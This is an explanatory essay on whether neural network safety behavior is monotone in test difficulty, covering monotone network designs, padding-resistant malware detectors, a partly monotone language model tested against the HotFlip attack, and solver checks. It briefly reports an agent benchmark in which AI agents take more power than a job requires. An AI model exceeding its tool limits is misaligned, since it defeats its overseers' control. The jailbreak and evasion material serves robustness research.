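# Monotonicity Guarantees for Neural Network Safety Behavior

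## What it would mean for safety behavior to be monotone

A safety test puts a neural network, the kind of trained program behind chatbots and image classifiers, into a situation and records whether it behaves acceptably. Some situations are harder than others. A user may ask for dangerous information outright or after an hour of persuasion, and a camera image may be clear or noisy. Safety behavior is *monotone* along a dimension of difficulty if a network that behaves safely on a harder case also behaves safely on every easier one. An evaluator who knew this about a network could skip all the easier tests once it passed a hard one. The practical question is when, if ever, skipping them is justified.

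Monotonicity is attractive because of the form safety claims take. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) borrows a definition from software verification, in which a safety property is the claim that a bad thing never happens. Logicians call this a Π₁ claim because it applies to every input and every number of steps a program might run. A single bad run refutes it, but no finite list of passed tests proves it, since each pass covers one input and there are infinitely many. With a reliable order of difficulty, one pass would also cover every easier case, including untested ones.

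### Order, frontier and reversal

Difficulty usually has more than one dimension, so the natural ranking of cases is a *partial order*, in which some pairs of cases cannot be ranked. For a chatbot, the two dimensions might be the length of the conversation before a harmful request and the number of times the user repeats that request. A case with fifty messages and three repeats is then harder than one with ten messages and one repeat, because it is harder in both dimensions. But fifty messages with one repeat cannot be ranked against ten messages with three, because each is harder in only one dimension.

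Write *x* ≤ *y* when case *y* is at least as hard as case *x* in every respect, and let *f*(*x*) be 0 if the network behaves safely on *x* and 1 if it fails. The function *f* is monotone, or order-preserving, if

*x* ≤ *y* implies *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*y*).

Monotonicity means that the output never decreases as the input moves up the order. Equivalently, the set of failures is *upward-closed*, meaning that every case harder than a failure is also a failure. Every case easier than a pass is therefore a pass. The boundary between passes and failures is called the *frontier*, and the easiest failures, those with no other failure below them, determine all of it.

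A *reversal* is a pass on a harder case and a failure on a comparable easier one. A single reversal shows that *f* is not monotone.

Reversals occur even where physical intuition strongly suggests which conditions are harder. Automatic emergency braking stops a car when a crash is imminent, which should be harder at higher speeds. But *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a 2024 rule from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports that two vehicles did better at 48 km/h than at 40 km/h when approaching a stopped car. In further tests in 2023, a BMW iX hit the stopped target in two of five runs at 40 km/h and in one of five at 50 km/h. Some vehicles struck a pedestrian dummy at 10 km/h and avoided it at much higher speeds. Honda had proposed testing only the worst-case combinations of speed, distance and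 deceleration. NHTSA refused and kept a range of test speeds because cars had sometimes avoided the target at higher speeds and hit it at lower ones.

The difference between two hits in five and one in five could be luck. The same difficulty arises with chatbots, which can answer the same prompt differently each time. For such systems, *f*(*x*) is better read as the probability of failure on *x*, and monotonicity means that this probability never falls as cases get harder. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that evaluators often take only one output per prompt, especially when they test jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. It argues that even hundreds of samples per prompt are probably too few to know how prone a model is to misbehave. When two cases are compared on one run each, chance may therefore create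 or hide a reversal.

### What an exact order would save

Suppose a single dimension has 1,000 levels and the network is exactly monotone along it. The frontier between passing and failing can be in 1,001 places, from failing every level to passing every level. The evaluator starts at level 500. If the network passes, it must also pass every lower level, so the next test is at 750; if it fails, it must also fail every higher level, so the next test is at 250. Each test roughly halves the number of possible places, and since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, ten tests are always enough to find the frontier, instead of the 1,000 needed to test every level.

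Three dimensions with ten levels each also give 1,000 combinations. The combination at the top of all three dimensions outranks every other one, so a pass there covers all 1,000. If the network fails there, the evaluator has learned nothing about the remaining 999. If the levels are numbered from 0 to 9, there are 75 combinations whose levels add up to 13. No two of these are comparable, because raising one level means lowering another. Suppose that every combination with a smaller sum passes and every one with a larger sum fails. Any mixture of passes and failures among the 75 is then consistent with monotonicity, so testing one gives no information about the others, and the evaluator has to test them all.

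The size of the largest set of mutually incomparable cases is the *width* of the order, and for this grid it is 75. *Dedekind's problem in the hypergrid* (2023), a paper on counting monotone functions, shows that an order of width *w* contains at least 2 to the power *w* different sets of mutually incomparable elements. Each such set is a possible frontier, so this grid has at least 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²², possible frontiers. Telling them apart with pass-or-fail tests takes at least 75 tests in the worst case, which is far fewer than 1,000 but many more than one.

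Real results are rarely perfectly monotone, and this affects how many tests monotonicity can save. *Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations* (Tao, 2025) considers a tester who has *n* cases with hidden results, must run a test to reveal each one, and wants the monotone rule that disagrees with the fewest results. Finding that rule with a probability above two-thirds takes a number of tests proportional to *n*, even on a single dimension and even if the tester knows in advance how many disagreements the best rule has. If the tester will accept up to twice as many disagreements on average, the number of tests drops back to roughly the width times a logarithm. With two or more dimensions, the width can be anything from 1 to *n*. At a width of *n*, no two cases are comparable, so the order doesn't reduce the number of tests.

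Suppose a network passes levels 1 to 800 out of 1,000, except for level 137, and fails the rest. An evaluator using binary search sees a pass at level 500, tests nothing below it, and puts the frontier at 800. That frontier is wrong about only one of the 1,000 results, but it may be worthless as a safety finding if level 137 is the case that hurts someone.

Software engineers have relied on the same assumption for years in delta debugging, a method for shrinking a program that triggers a bug to a small one that still triggers it. The method assumes that if a program triggers the bug, so does every larger program containing it. When a program doesn't trigger the bug, the engineer can therefore skip testing any smaller program it contains. Tao and Xue (2025) note in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* that this assumption does not always hold in practice.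 Their method uses how often past tests have obeyed or violated the assumption to calculate a degree of confidence in it, then skips a test that looks redundant with that probability. Compared with CHISEL, an existing tool, it cut processing time by 59.2 percent and produced final programs that were 6.7 percent smaller. Skipping tests this way is reasonable in debugging, where a wrongly skipped test leaves the final program somewhat larger than necessary, but a wrongly skipped safety test can leave a dangerous failure in place.

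### Falling averages and improving models

Studies often find that average pass rates fall as tests get harder and that more capable models pass more tests. These findings don't establish that safety is monotone, because both can hold even when reversals are widespread, as in this invented set of results for three networks on six tests.

| Network | Easy 1 | Easy 2 | Medium 1 | Medium 2 | Hard 1 | Hard 2 | Passes |
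|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail | 2 |
| B | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail | 3 |
| C | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | 4 |

The networks together pass four of six attempts at the easy level, three at the medium level and two at the hard level. From A to C, each network passes one more test than the last, but every network has at least one reversal. If an evaluator took each pass as proof that the network would also pass every test at the easier levels, six of their 14 conclusions would be false. Three of those six concern network C, the most capable, which fails an easy test that both others pass.

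Published benchmarks mostly report averages. *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (2026) tested 14 language models on tasks in Chinese minority languages, sorted into five levels of difficulty, and scores fell at every step. The best commercial model, Gemini-3-Flash, dropped from 71.21 points to 34.54, and the open-source models dropped from 26–32 points to 3–12. This is good evidence that the levels track difficulty across the benchmark as a whole, but we can't infer from a model's correct answer to a hard question that it will answer any particular easier question correctly.

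An average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. The evaluation organization METR has published an example, though it concerns ability rather than safety. METR measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a human expert, fits a curve of success against task length for each AI agent, and defines the agent's time horizon as the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. For GPT-5 this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks taking humans between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50 percent is thus largely an average of consistent success on some tasks and consistent failure on others.

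*FORTIS* (2026) measured how often AI agents take more power than a job requires, for instance by going beyond the written limits of a tool. In one of the harder settings, moving from Claude Sonnet to the larger Claude Opus cut the failure rate by 21.7 points. The paper still concludes that scale "redistributes failure" and does not improve this kind of safety in general. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together, gives a probability of passing. Like a failure rate, this probability does not guarantee how a single network will do on a single item.

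### Monotone by nesting

There is one kind of order that every network respects. Suppose that the result of a test is the worst outcome over a whole set of inputs, and that the harder test uses a larger set containing the smaller one. The worst outcome over the larger set can never be better than the worst outcome over the smaller set, because the larger set includes whichever input produced it. In symbols, if *A* is contained in *B*, then

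max of *f* over *A* ≤ max of *f* over *B*.

If *A* is contained in *B*, a network that never fails on *B* never fails on *A*. For example, an image classifier that withstands every change of up to eight brightness steps per pixel also withstands every change of up to four. For the same reason, a certified radius, the size of input change up to which a mathematical guarantee holds, also covers all smaller changes.

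Such an order is *monotone by nesting*. It holds for a well-trained network and for one with random weights, so we learn nothing about the network by observing it. It also does not rank individual inputs. An image with a large change may pass while one with a small change fails, even though both are within eight steps of the original.

The worst outcome is hard to find. Suppose one team tries 1,000 attacks from a broad family and finds no failure, while a second team tries 100 attacks from a narrower family within it and finds one. The second team's failure also belongs to the broad family, so the broad family's true worst outcome is still at least as bad as the narrower family's, but the first team missed it. Measured results can therefore reverse this order even though the true worst outcomes cannot, and a search that finds no failure in a large set does not rule out failures in its subsets.

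How much a clean search does show depends on how rare the failures are. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two hypotheses about a model, that its rate of harmful output is *p* and that it is some fraction of *p*. Taking the fraction as one half, *n* independent prompts without a harmful output multiply the odds in favor of the higher rate by

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ.

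If *p* is one in a hundred, 138 clean prompts halve those odds and 458 cut them to a tenth. If *p* is one in a thousand, 520 clean prompts multiply them by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. An evaluator who runs 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds once *p* falls below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that benchmarks are informative about common harms and that rare catastrophic ones need some other kind of evidence. The worst outcome over a set is the extreme case, because calling it safe means claiming that the failure rate is exactly zero.

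A larger sample helps only if it is varied enough. METR (2026) estimated that measuring the task length at which an agent succeeds 99 percent of the time would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length. A less diverse sample could miss the type of task the agent fails at in actual use. To establish the worst outcome with certainty, the evaluator has to test every input in the set or prove something that holds for all of them.

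### Choosing the order before the results

Any claim of monotonicity depends on the order used, and a bad choice of order can make the claim empty. Given one network's results on 1,000 cases, anyone can list the passes first and the failures last, call the list a scale of difficulty, and report that the network is perfectly monotone along it. This works for any set of results. It is harder with two networks, because a single list can fit both only if one network's failures include all of the other's. An order in which almost no cases are comparable can also make the claim empty, because it leaves few pairs of cases where a reversal could occur or where one result could be inferred from the other.

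An evaluator who wants to skip tests therefore has to order the cases by something other than the results, and do so before seeing them. The order must also cover new cases. A list of past results can't rank a prompt written tomorrow, but a car's speed, the size of a change to an image or the time a human expert needs can be measured before the system is tested. When an order meets both conditions, tests can refute the claim of monotonicity. Speed met both conditions in the braking tests, and the reversals still appeared.

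## Networks built to be monotone

Speed set the order of the braking tests in advance, but nothing in the cars forced their behavior to follow it. A designer can build a neural network that must follow an order, whatever the network learns. The oldest method, which *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) credits to Archer and Wang (1993), forbids negative weights.

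### The proof, layer by layer

A network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. A common activation function is ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves other totals unchanged. The network is monotone if no weight is negative and no activation function falls as its input rises.

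To see why, take two inputs with *x* ≤ *x*′, so that every number in *x*′ is at least as large as its counterpart in *x*. For a unit with weights *w*ᵢ and bias *b*, the two totals differ by

(Σ *w*ᵢ*x*′ᵢ + *b*) − (Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *b*) = Σ *w*ᵢ(*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ) ≥ 0,

because each term on the right is a product of two non-negative numbers. The bias cancels, so it may have any sign. The activation function keeps the two totals in order, which means that every unit in the first layer gives at least as large an output for *x*′ as for *x*. Those outputs are the inputs to the second layer, where the same argument applies, and so on to the end.

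Here is a small network with two inputs and two hidden units:

*h*₁ = max(0, 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 3)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + 3*x*₂ − 2)

*y* = *h*₁ + 2*h*₂

At the input (1, 1) the hidden units give 0 and 2, so *y* is 4. Raising the first input to 2 gives 2 and 3, and *y* rises to 8. Suppose one weight is made negative, so that *y* = −4*h*₁ + 2*h*₂. The output at (1, 1) is still 4, but raising the first input to 2 now lowers it to −2.

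Training cannot break the guarantee as long as the weights stay non-negative. Designers often ensure this by training an unrestricted number *v* and using log(1 + *e*ᵛ), which is always positive, as the weight. The guarantee covers only the direction of change, so a network whose weights are all zero is monotone even though it gives the same output for every input.

What monotonicity can do is turn a few checks into a proof about every input. Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, use it to build networks that never underestimate a quantity such as a vehicle's braking distance. Suppose that the true distance *D* never falls as speed rises, and divide the speeds into steps of 10 km/h. The designer trains a monotone network *N* until its estimate at the bottom of each step is at least the true distance at the top. Then at 14 km/h, for example,

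*N*(14) ≥ *N*(10) ≥ *D*(20) ≥ *D*(14),

and the same reasoning covers every other speed. The drawback is that the number of checks can explode with the number of inputs. Ten steps for each of ten inputs would make ten billion boxes to check. Gauffriau and colleagues use larger boxes where the true function is nearly flat, but they still restrict the method to a moderate number of inputs. Control engineers also use monotone networks as barrier certificates, which prove that a system never reaches an unsafe state.

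### Constraining only some inputs

Often a designer knows which way the output should move for only some of the inputs. A higher dose of a drug should never lower its predicted toxicity, but the designer may have no such expectation about the patient's age. In a *partially monotone* network, the first-layer weights on the dose must be non-negative, those on age can have any sign, and all weights in later layers must be non-negative. When the proof compares two patients of the same age, the age terms cancel along with the bias, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. If raising an input should never raise the output, the designer makes that input's first-layer weights non-positive.

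Leaving some inputs unconstrained means the guarantee covers fewer pairs of cases. It doesn't cover two patients of different ages, even if one takes a far higher dose. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 levels of a constrained input and 50 settings of a free one. Each setting has its own frontier, so binary search takes up to 500 tests instead of ten.

### Which functions monotone networks can represent

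The simplest design, a network with non-negative weights and ReLU, can only produce convex functions, whose slope never decreases. It can't represent a risk that rises and then levels off, such as min(*x*, 1) for *x* between 0 and 2. A convex function's value at 1 is at most the average of its values at 0 and 2. If the network were within *e* of the target everywhere, its value at 1 would be at least 1 − *e* and that average would be at most ½ + *e*, so *e* must be at least ¼, however large the network is.

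Joseph Sill's monotonic networks, from the late 1990s, avoid this by taking minimums and maximums of linear functions with non-negative weights. The minimum of the line *x* and the constant 1 is the function above. With enough pieces, these networks can approximate any continuous monotone function. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026) reports that they were hard to train until a smooth version appeared in 2024.

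Daniels and Velikova proved in 2010 that ordinary layers with non-negative weights can also approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded region as closely as desired, given a suitable activation function. Their theorem uses *d* hidden layers for *d* inputs, so the network gets deeper with every added input. Their proof uses a step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else. Gradient-based training can't learn from a flat function, so Gauffriau and colleagues replace the step with a steep but smooth curve.

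Deep lattice networks, introduced in 2017, store output values at the points of a grid and interpolate between them. Linear constraints keep the stored values from decreasing as any input increases. A fine enough grid can approximate any continuous monotone function, but even with two points per input, a single grid stores 1,024 values for ten inputs and over a million for twenty. Deep lattice networks combine several grids with curves that rescale each input. Tan notes that companies have used these networks in production ranking systems.

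Later work went back to ordinary layers and changed the activation function. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023) use each activation function in three versions: the original, a mirror image that levels off on the other side, and a bounded one. For ReLU, the mirror image is min(0, *x*), and a single mirrored unit gives min(*x*, 1) exactly, as 1 + min(0, *x* − 1). *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* explains that all three versions are non-decreasing and that together they let the network approximate any continuous monotone function.

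Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, showed that bounded activations are unnecessary. Alternating between activations that level off on the left and activations that level off on the right is enough. Plain ReLU also works if every weight is non-positive and the network has at least four layers. Each layer of non-positive weights reverses the order and the next one restores it. For example, the function 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*) has two weights of −1 and equals min(*x*, 1). Non-negative weights are therefore sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary. Training is still sensitive to the starting weights, because bad ones can leave many units on the flat part of their activation functions, where they learn slowly.

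In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, each connection between two units has a learned curve, a function of one variable, instead of a single weight. Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, force each curve to rise by building its coefficients from positive increments, so a person can plot every curve and see how it affects the output. On random monotone polynomials with six inputs, their network had a median squared error of 0.05, compared with 0.02 for the smooth version of Sill's design and 16,063 for an unconstrained Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which overfitted badly. The constraint can therefore improve accuracy when the target is monotone.

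Krasnov and colleagues also prove that, even for targets that are not monotone, if an ordinary network sorts a dataset into separate round clusters using *N* output numbers, a monotone network can produce the same grouping with at most 2*N*. They split each non-monotone output into a rising part and a falling part. On the interval from −1 to 1, for example, *x*² is the difference between *x*² + 2*x* and 2*x*, both of which rise, so a monotone network can output the two separately. Recovering *x*² requires subtracting one from the other, and subtraction is not monotone, so doubling the outputs preserves the information but does not make a non-monotone decision monotone.

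Some designers only encourage monotonicity. *DIM* (Salim, Yu and Zhao, 2025) adds a penalty during training when predictions fall short of a rising trend. Penalties reduce reversals but don't rule them out, and Tan points out that those that remain depend on the input and are hard to audit. A designer can also train a network without constraints and check afterward whether it is monotone.

### Malware detectors that padding cannot fool

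The clearest security use of monotone models is detecting malware. Many detectors compute a suspicion score from a list of a program's features, such as the system functions it calls and the permissions it requests. Attackers found they could lower the score by padding malware with harmless content. Padding is easy and doesn't stop the malware from working, whereas removing a feature may break it.

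Programs can be ordered by their contents, with one ranking above another if it contains everything in the other and possibly more. If the suspicion score is monotone in this order, a detector that flags a piece of malware also flags the unlimited number of variants made by padding it. The unpadded malware is therefore the hardest version to detect.

The first such malware detector used decision trees instead of a neural network. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) identified which features of an existing detector an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. They kept imported functions because these are easier to add than to remove. They recorded the absence of a trusted digital signature as the suspicious value, since an attacker can remove a signature but would struggle to obtain one. They dropped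 the internet addresses a program contacts, which an attacker can change at will.

At a false alarm rate of about 1 percent, the monotone detector caught 61.9 percent of malware and an ordinary one caught 74.6 percent. Incer and colleagues call this difference of about 13 points the "cost of security." Part of it comes from discarding about half of the 200,000 features, so it does not isolate the effect of monotonicity. They recovered most of the loss by flagging a program if either detector flagged it. One combination caught 73 percent of malware, and the 56 percent that the monotone detector caught by itself remained safe from changes that are easy to make.

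Neural versions followed the same year. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, trained a network with only non-negative weights. It missed 6.29 percent of malware at a false alarm rate of 0.75 percent. Penalizing negative weights instead of forbidding them gave worse results on every measure. Fleshman, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, reported that non-negative weights cut successful evasions to almost zero for malware and exactly zero for spam. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applied the idea to a log of what a program does as it runs. A new line in the log can never lower the suspicion score, so later harmless activity can't cancel an alarm.

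Microsoft added monotone models to its antivirus service in late 2018. They catch less malware overall than its ordinary models, so it runs both kinds. It reports that one monotone model protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else catches. The proof that padding can't help holds only if the designer is right about what attackers can and can't do. Microsoft describes attackers who impersonate real businesses to obtain trusted certificates and sign their malware with them, so its monotone models ignore certificates.

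A monotone detector's robustness also depends on how it turns a program into numbers. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove that a detector resists a given set of changes if the changes never lower any feature and the score never falls when features rise. EMBER, a widely used set of features for Windows programs, fails the first condition. It includes the proportion of text made up of each character, and adding new text can lower the proportion of characters already there. In tests with eight automated attacks, a monotone network using EMBER resisted the attacks on 71.5 percent of malware samples, compared with 82.0 percent for an ordinary network.

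Gimenez and colleagues then chose 40 features that are hard to lower. With these, none of the eight attacks beat the monotone network, but it was much worse than an ordinary network with the same features at telling malware from harmless programs. Given one of each, the monotone network would score the malware higher 69.0 percent of the time, compared with 89.9 percent for the ordinary network and 50 percent for guessing. None of the attacks beat the ordinary network either, although there is no proof that other attacks would also fail against it.

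Conversely, any robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one with suitably transformed features. The proof builds those features by ranking programs according to the detector's own scores. Such a ranking always exists, but building it this way requires a robust detector, so the result doesn't help a designer who doesn't have one yet.

Recent work has made monotonic networks less restrictive. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, observe that ordinary detectors in effect add up the evidence from all features, so enough harmless features can outweigh the malicious ones. Their detector, MalSets, instead converts each feature into 200 numbers and keeps the largest value in each of the 200 positions. Adding a feature can raise these maximums but can't lower them. Only the final layer, which turns the maximums into a score, needs non-negative weights, so the part that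 converts features into numbers can be trained without that constraint.

Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on Android apps from 2021, updated them monthly, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Attackers could insert up to 100 pieces of code taken from harmless apps, and the strongest attacker knew the detector's weights. F1 is a score out of 100 that is high only if a detector catches most malware and raises few false alarms.

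| Detector | F1 without attack | Detected malware that the strongest attacker hid |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin, an ordinary network from 2017 | 37.5 | 100% |
| DeepDrebin with a non-negative output layer only | 17.5 | 100% |
| DeepDrebin with non-negative weights throughout | 13.1 | 0% |
| MalSets without the monotone final layer | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% |

MalSets has an F1 score about a fifth lower than its unconstrained version, but it still does better than ten of the 12 existing detectors in the comparison. In the second row, constraining only the output layer of DeepDrebin cut its F1 score by more than half and stopped none of the strongest attacks, because added features could still lower that layer's inputs.

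Monotonicity makes some errors unavoidable. If a harmless app contains every feature of a malicious one, a monotone detector that flags the malware must also flag the harmless app. Herzog and colleagues estimate that this overlap affects 32 percent of malware when the detector uses a fixed list of 10,000 features, and 3 percent when it uses every feature. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang, She and colleagues (2019) consider full monotonicity too strong for a similar reason. They propose a narrower guarantee that inserting content will not hide a malicious PDF.

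Attackers can still disguise or remove malicious features without breaking the program, a problem Herzog and colleagues leave open, or plant misleading examples in the detector's training data.

### A partly monotone language model

Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, applied the idea to language models. They trained T5-small, a model of about 60 million parameters, to summarize text. Like other transformers, it alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and feed-forward layers, which process each word's internal representation separately. The feed-forward layers hold about 40 percent of the parameters, and the researchers made only these layers monotone.

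An internal representation is a list of numbers *h* with no obvious order of its own. The design therefore picks out a few directions in it, called semantic axes, and measures *h* along them. Multiplying *h* by a fixed matrix *A* gives its coordinates *Ah* on these axes, and one representation ranks above another if it is at least as high on every axis. The paper suggests finding the axes from pairs of prompts in which one is stronger than the other, for instance because it adds a safety instruction. Each feed-forward layer then computes

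*F*(*h*) = *h* + *A*⁺*g*(*Ah*),

where *g* is a small network with non-negative weights and *A*⁺ is a matrix chosen so that *AA*⁺ is the identity. Multiplying both sides by *A* gives *AF*(*h*) = *Ah* + *g*(*Ah*). Both terms on the right are monotone in *Ah*, so a representation that enters the layer higher on the axes also leaves it higher.

The monotone model and an ordinary baseline started from the same pretrained T5-small and trained on the same roughly 150,000 examples. When summarizing 200 news articles, the monotone model scored 24.2 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary. The baseline scored 25.0 and the original T5-small scored 26.6. The difference between the monotone model and the baseline is well within the margin of error.

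The main attack, HotFlip, replaces five tokens (words or pieces of words) to make the model perform worse. It chooses the tokens and their replacements using the gradient, which estimates how much a small change to each token would change the model's error. The paper first defines success as a drop of more than 10 percent in ROUGE-L, but when reporting the results it defines success as a rise of more than 10 percent in the loss, the measure of error used in training.

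| Model | Attack success, 100 articles | Average relative rise in loss | Average absolute rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original T5-small | 69% | 21.3% | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuned baseline | 63% | 16.2% | 0.35 |
| Monotone | 19% | 5.2% | 0.14 |

The monotone model starts with a higher loss, so the same absolute damage is a smaller percentage of it. Dividing the absolute rises by the relative ones gives a loss before the attack of roughly 2.7 for the monotone model and 2.2 for the baseline. If the baseline's rise of 0.35 had started from 2.7, it would have been about 13 percent instead of 16.2, still far above the monotone model's 5.2. The higher starting loss therefore explains about three of the 11 points between the two models. It also somewhat inflates the gap in success rates, because an attack had to add about 0.27 to the monotone model's loss to count as a success, and only 0.22 to the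 baseline's. But it can't explain why the absolute damage to the monotone model was 60 percent smaller.

A better explanation may be that the attack became weaker. Cooper and colleagues argue that non-negative weights push some units onto the flat part of their activation functions, where the gradient nearly vanishes, and that further increases along the axes keep them there. HotFlip uses the gradient to choose replacements, so a weak gradient could make it miss damaging ones. To test this, one could choose replacements using the baseline and try them on the monotone model, or search for them by trial and error.

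The paper's second attack comes closer to such a search. It looks for a short string of tokens that raises the loss when placed in front of any article. It barely affected any of the models, raising the loss by 0.73 percent for the monotone model and 0.89 percent for the baseline, so it doesn't settle the question. Repeating HotFlip with two more random seeds gave identical results, but these runs attacked the same trained models, so they don't measure how much the result would vary if the models were retrained.

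None of the tests involved a harmful request, although the paper presents its results as relevant to jailbreaks. The smaller rise in loss when the model summarized news under attack does not show that it would refuse such a request. The experiment supports only the conclusion that this change to the feed-forward layers made one small model much harder to disrupt with one gradient-based attack.

The model as a whole is also not monotone, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge. Between the monotone layers, T5 divides each representation by the root mean square of its entries, a measure of their typical size. This leaves the pair (1, 1) unchanged but turns (7, 1) into (1.4, 0.2), so raising the first number lowers the second. Attention takes weighted averages whose weights add up to one, so added text can draw weight away from the words already there, much as padding dilutes the evidence in an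 ordinary malware detector. An evaluator therefore can't infer how this model will behave on milder prompts from a test on an extreme one.

### Why text is hard to order

Making the whole model monotone would require an order on prompts, and the order that works for malware fails for text. Consider three requests, each of which adds words to the one before:

- Tell me how to make the poison.
- Don't tell me how to make the poison.
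- Don't forget to tell me how to make the poison.

Each request adds words to the one before it. The first and third requests ask for the recipe, and the second does not. If added words can never lower a filter's suspicion score, a filter that flags the first request must also flag the second. If added words can never raise the score, a filter that allows the second request must also allow the third. Adding code to malware leaves the malicious code in place and working, but adding a word to a sentence can change what the other words mean.

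Cooper and colleagues leave attention unconstrained for this reason, so it can handle negation and exceptions before the monotone layers refine the result. They order prompts by meaning instead of by words, and suggest, for example, that stating a more severe risk should never make a model more permissive. This rule can also fail in some contexts. A model may answer cautiously when someone asks what dose of a painkiller is dangerous, while a parent whose child has just swallowed a bottle of it describes a more severe risk but needs a fuller answer.

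Even with a good order of meanings, the model would still have to map a prompt's words to positions on the axes. The proof by Gimenez and colleagues needs both a monotone score and features that the attacker can't lower. In the T5 design, attention layers determine where a prompt falls on the axes, and they can move it in any direction. A wording that makes a harmful request look harmless on those axes would not violate the monotonicity of any layer.

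## Checking whether a trained network is monotone

Most neural networks have weights of both signs, so their design doesn't guarantee that they are monotone, and ordinary training often doesn't make them so. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) trained small networks on standard datasets where the right direction seems clear, such as fewer miles per gallon for a car with a larger engine. For 53 percent of the test cars, changing only the engine size could make the network predict more miles per gallon for a larger engine than for a smaller one. In a network that predicted heart disease, changing blood pressure and cholesterol could put predictions in the wrong order for 99 percent of test patients. In a network that predicted income, the rate for capital gains was only 1.4 percent.

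An evaluator who wants to rely on monotonicity therefore has to check for it. With access to the weights, the evaluator can sometimes prove that a network is monotone. An evaluator who can only run the network on chosen inputs can usually get only statistical evidence.

### Searching for a reversal with a solver

To check a network, a program can look for a reversal, a pair of inputs *x* ≤ *x*′ with *f*(*x*) > *f*(*x*′). *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) turns this search into a question about a single larger network, made of two copies of the original that run side by side, one on *x* and the other on *x*′. A solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of constraints, then searches for a reversal. If it proves that none exists, the original network is monotone over the whole range of inputs.

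Such a proof is possible because a ReLU unit is either on and passes its total along, or off and outputs zero. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear function, which is easy to analyze. The difficulty is that 100 units have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of states.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, search for a negative slope instead of a pair of inputs. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, let *w*ᵢ be the weight from the input to unit *i*, *a*ᵢ the weight from that unit to the output, and *z*ᵢ a variable that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The slope of the output with respect to the input is

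Σ *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ.

The solver finds the lowest value this sum takes anywhere in the input range. If that value is not negative, the network is monotone in that input. The method is called mixed-integer linear programming because some variables can take any value and others must be whole numbers.

The function *f*(*x*) = 3 max(0, *x*) − 2 max(0, *x* − 1) is monotone, but one of its weights is negative, so checking the signs of the weights would not establish this. Its slope is 0 when both units are off, 3 when only the first is on, and 1 when both are on. The slope would be −2 if only the second were on, but that is impossible because *x* would have to be both above 1 and at most 0. Solvers avoid checking every combination of on and off units by computing a lower bound on the slope for a group of combinations and discarding the group if the bound is not negative.

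Liu and colleagues checked networks with 100 hidden units in under four seconds on a 48-core computer. Depth is a bigger obstacle because the slope depends on every path from input to output, and three hidden layers of 20 units already have 8,000 paths. Liu and colleagues report that solvers can't check even this small network in a reasonable time, such as an hour.

They therefore split a deep network into blocks of two layers and check each block separately. A chain of monotone blocks is monotone, but a monotone network can still fail this check, for instance if two of its blocks each reverse the order. To get networks that pass, they penalize negative slopes in every block during training and increase the penalty tenfold whenever the check fails. The largest network in their main comparison, with 23,112 parameters, predicted whether people arrested in Florida would reoffend within two years.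 Its risk score could never fall as the number of past offenses rose. It was 68.8 percent accurate, compared with 67.3 percent for a network of the same structure with non-negative weights.

Liu and colleagues also show why plotting a network's output is a poor substitute for a proof. For one person in the Florida data, the score rose with each of the four constrained inputs when the other three stayed fixed, but lowering several of them together also raised the score. A function of two inputs behaves this way if its value is 3 at (0, 0), 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 2 at (1, 1). An evaluator who starts at (1, 1) and lowers either input alone sees the output fall to 1, as monotonicity requires, but misses the higher value at (0, 0).

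### Repairing a network that fails

Sivaraman and colleagues use the solver to correct a network's predictions. When the network receives an input *x*, the solver finds the highest output the network gives for *x* or any input below it, and the system returns that value instead:

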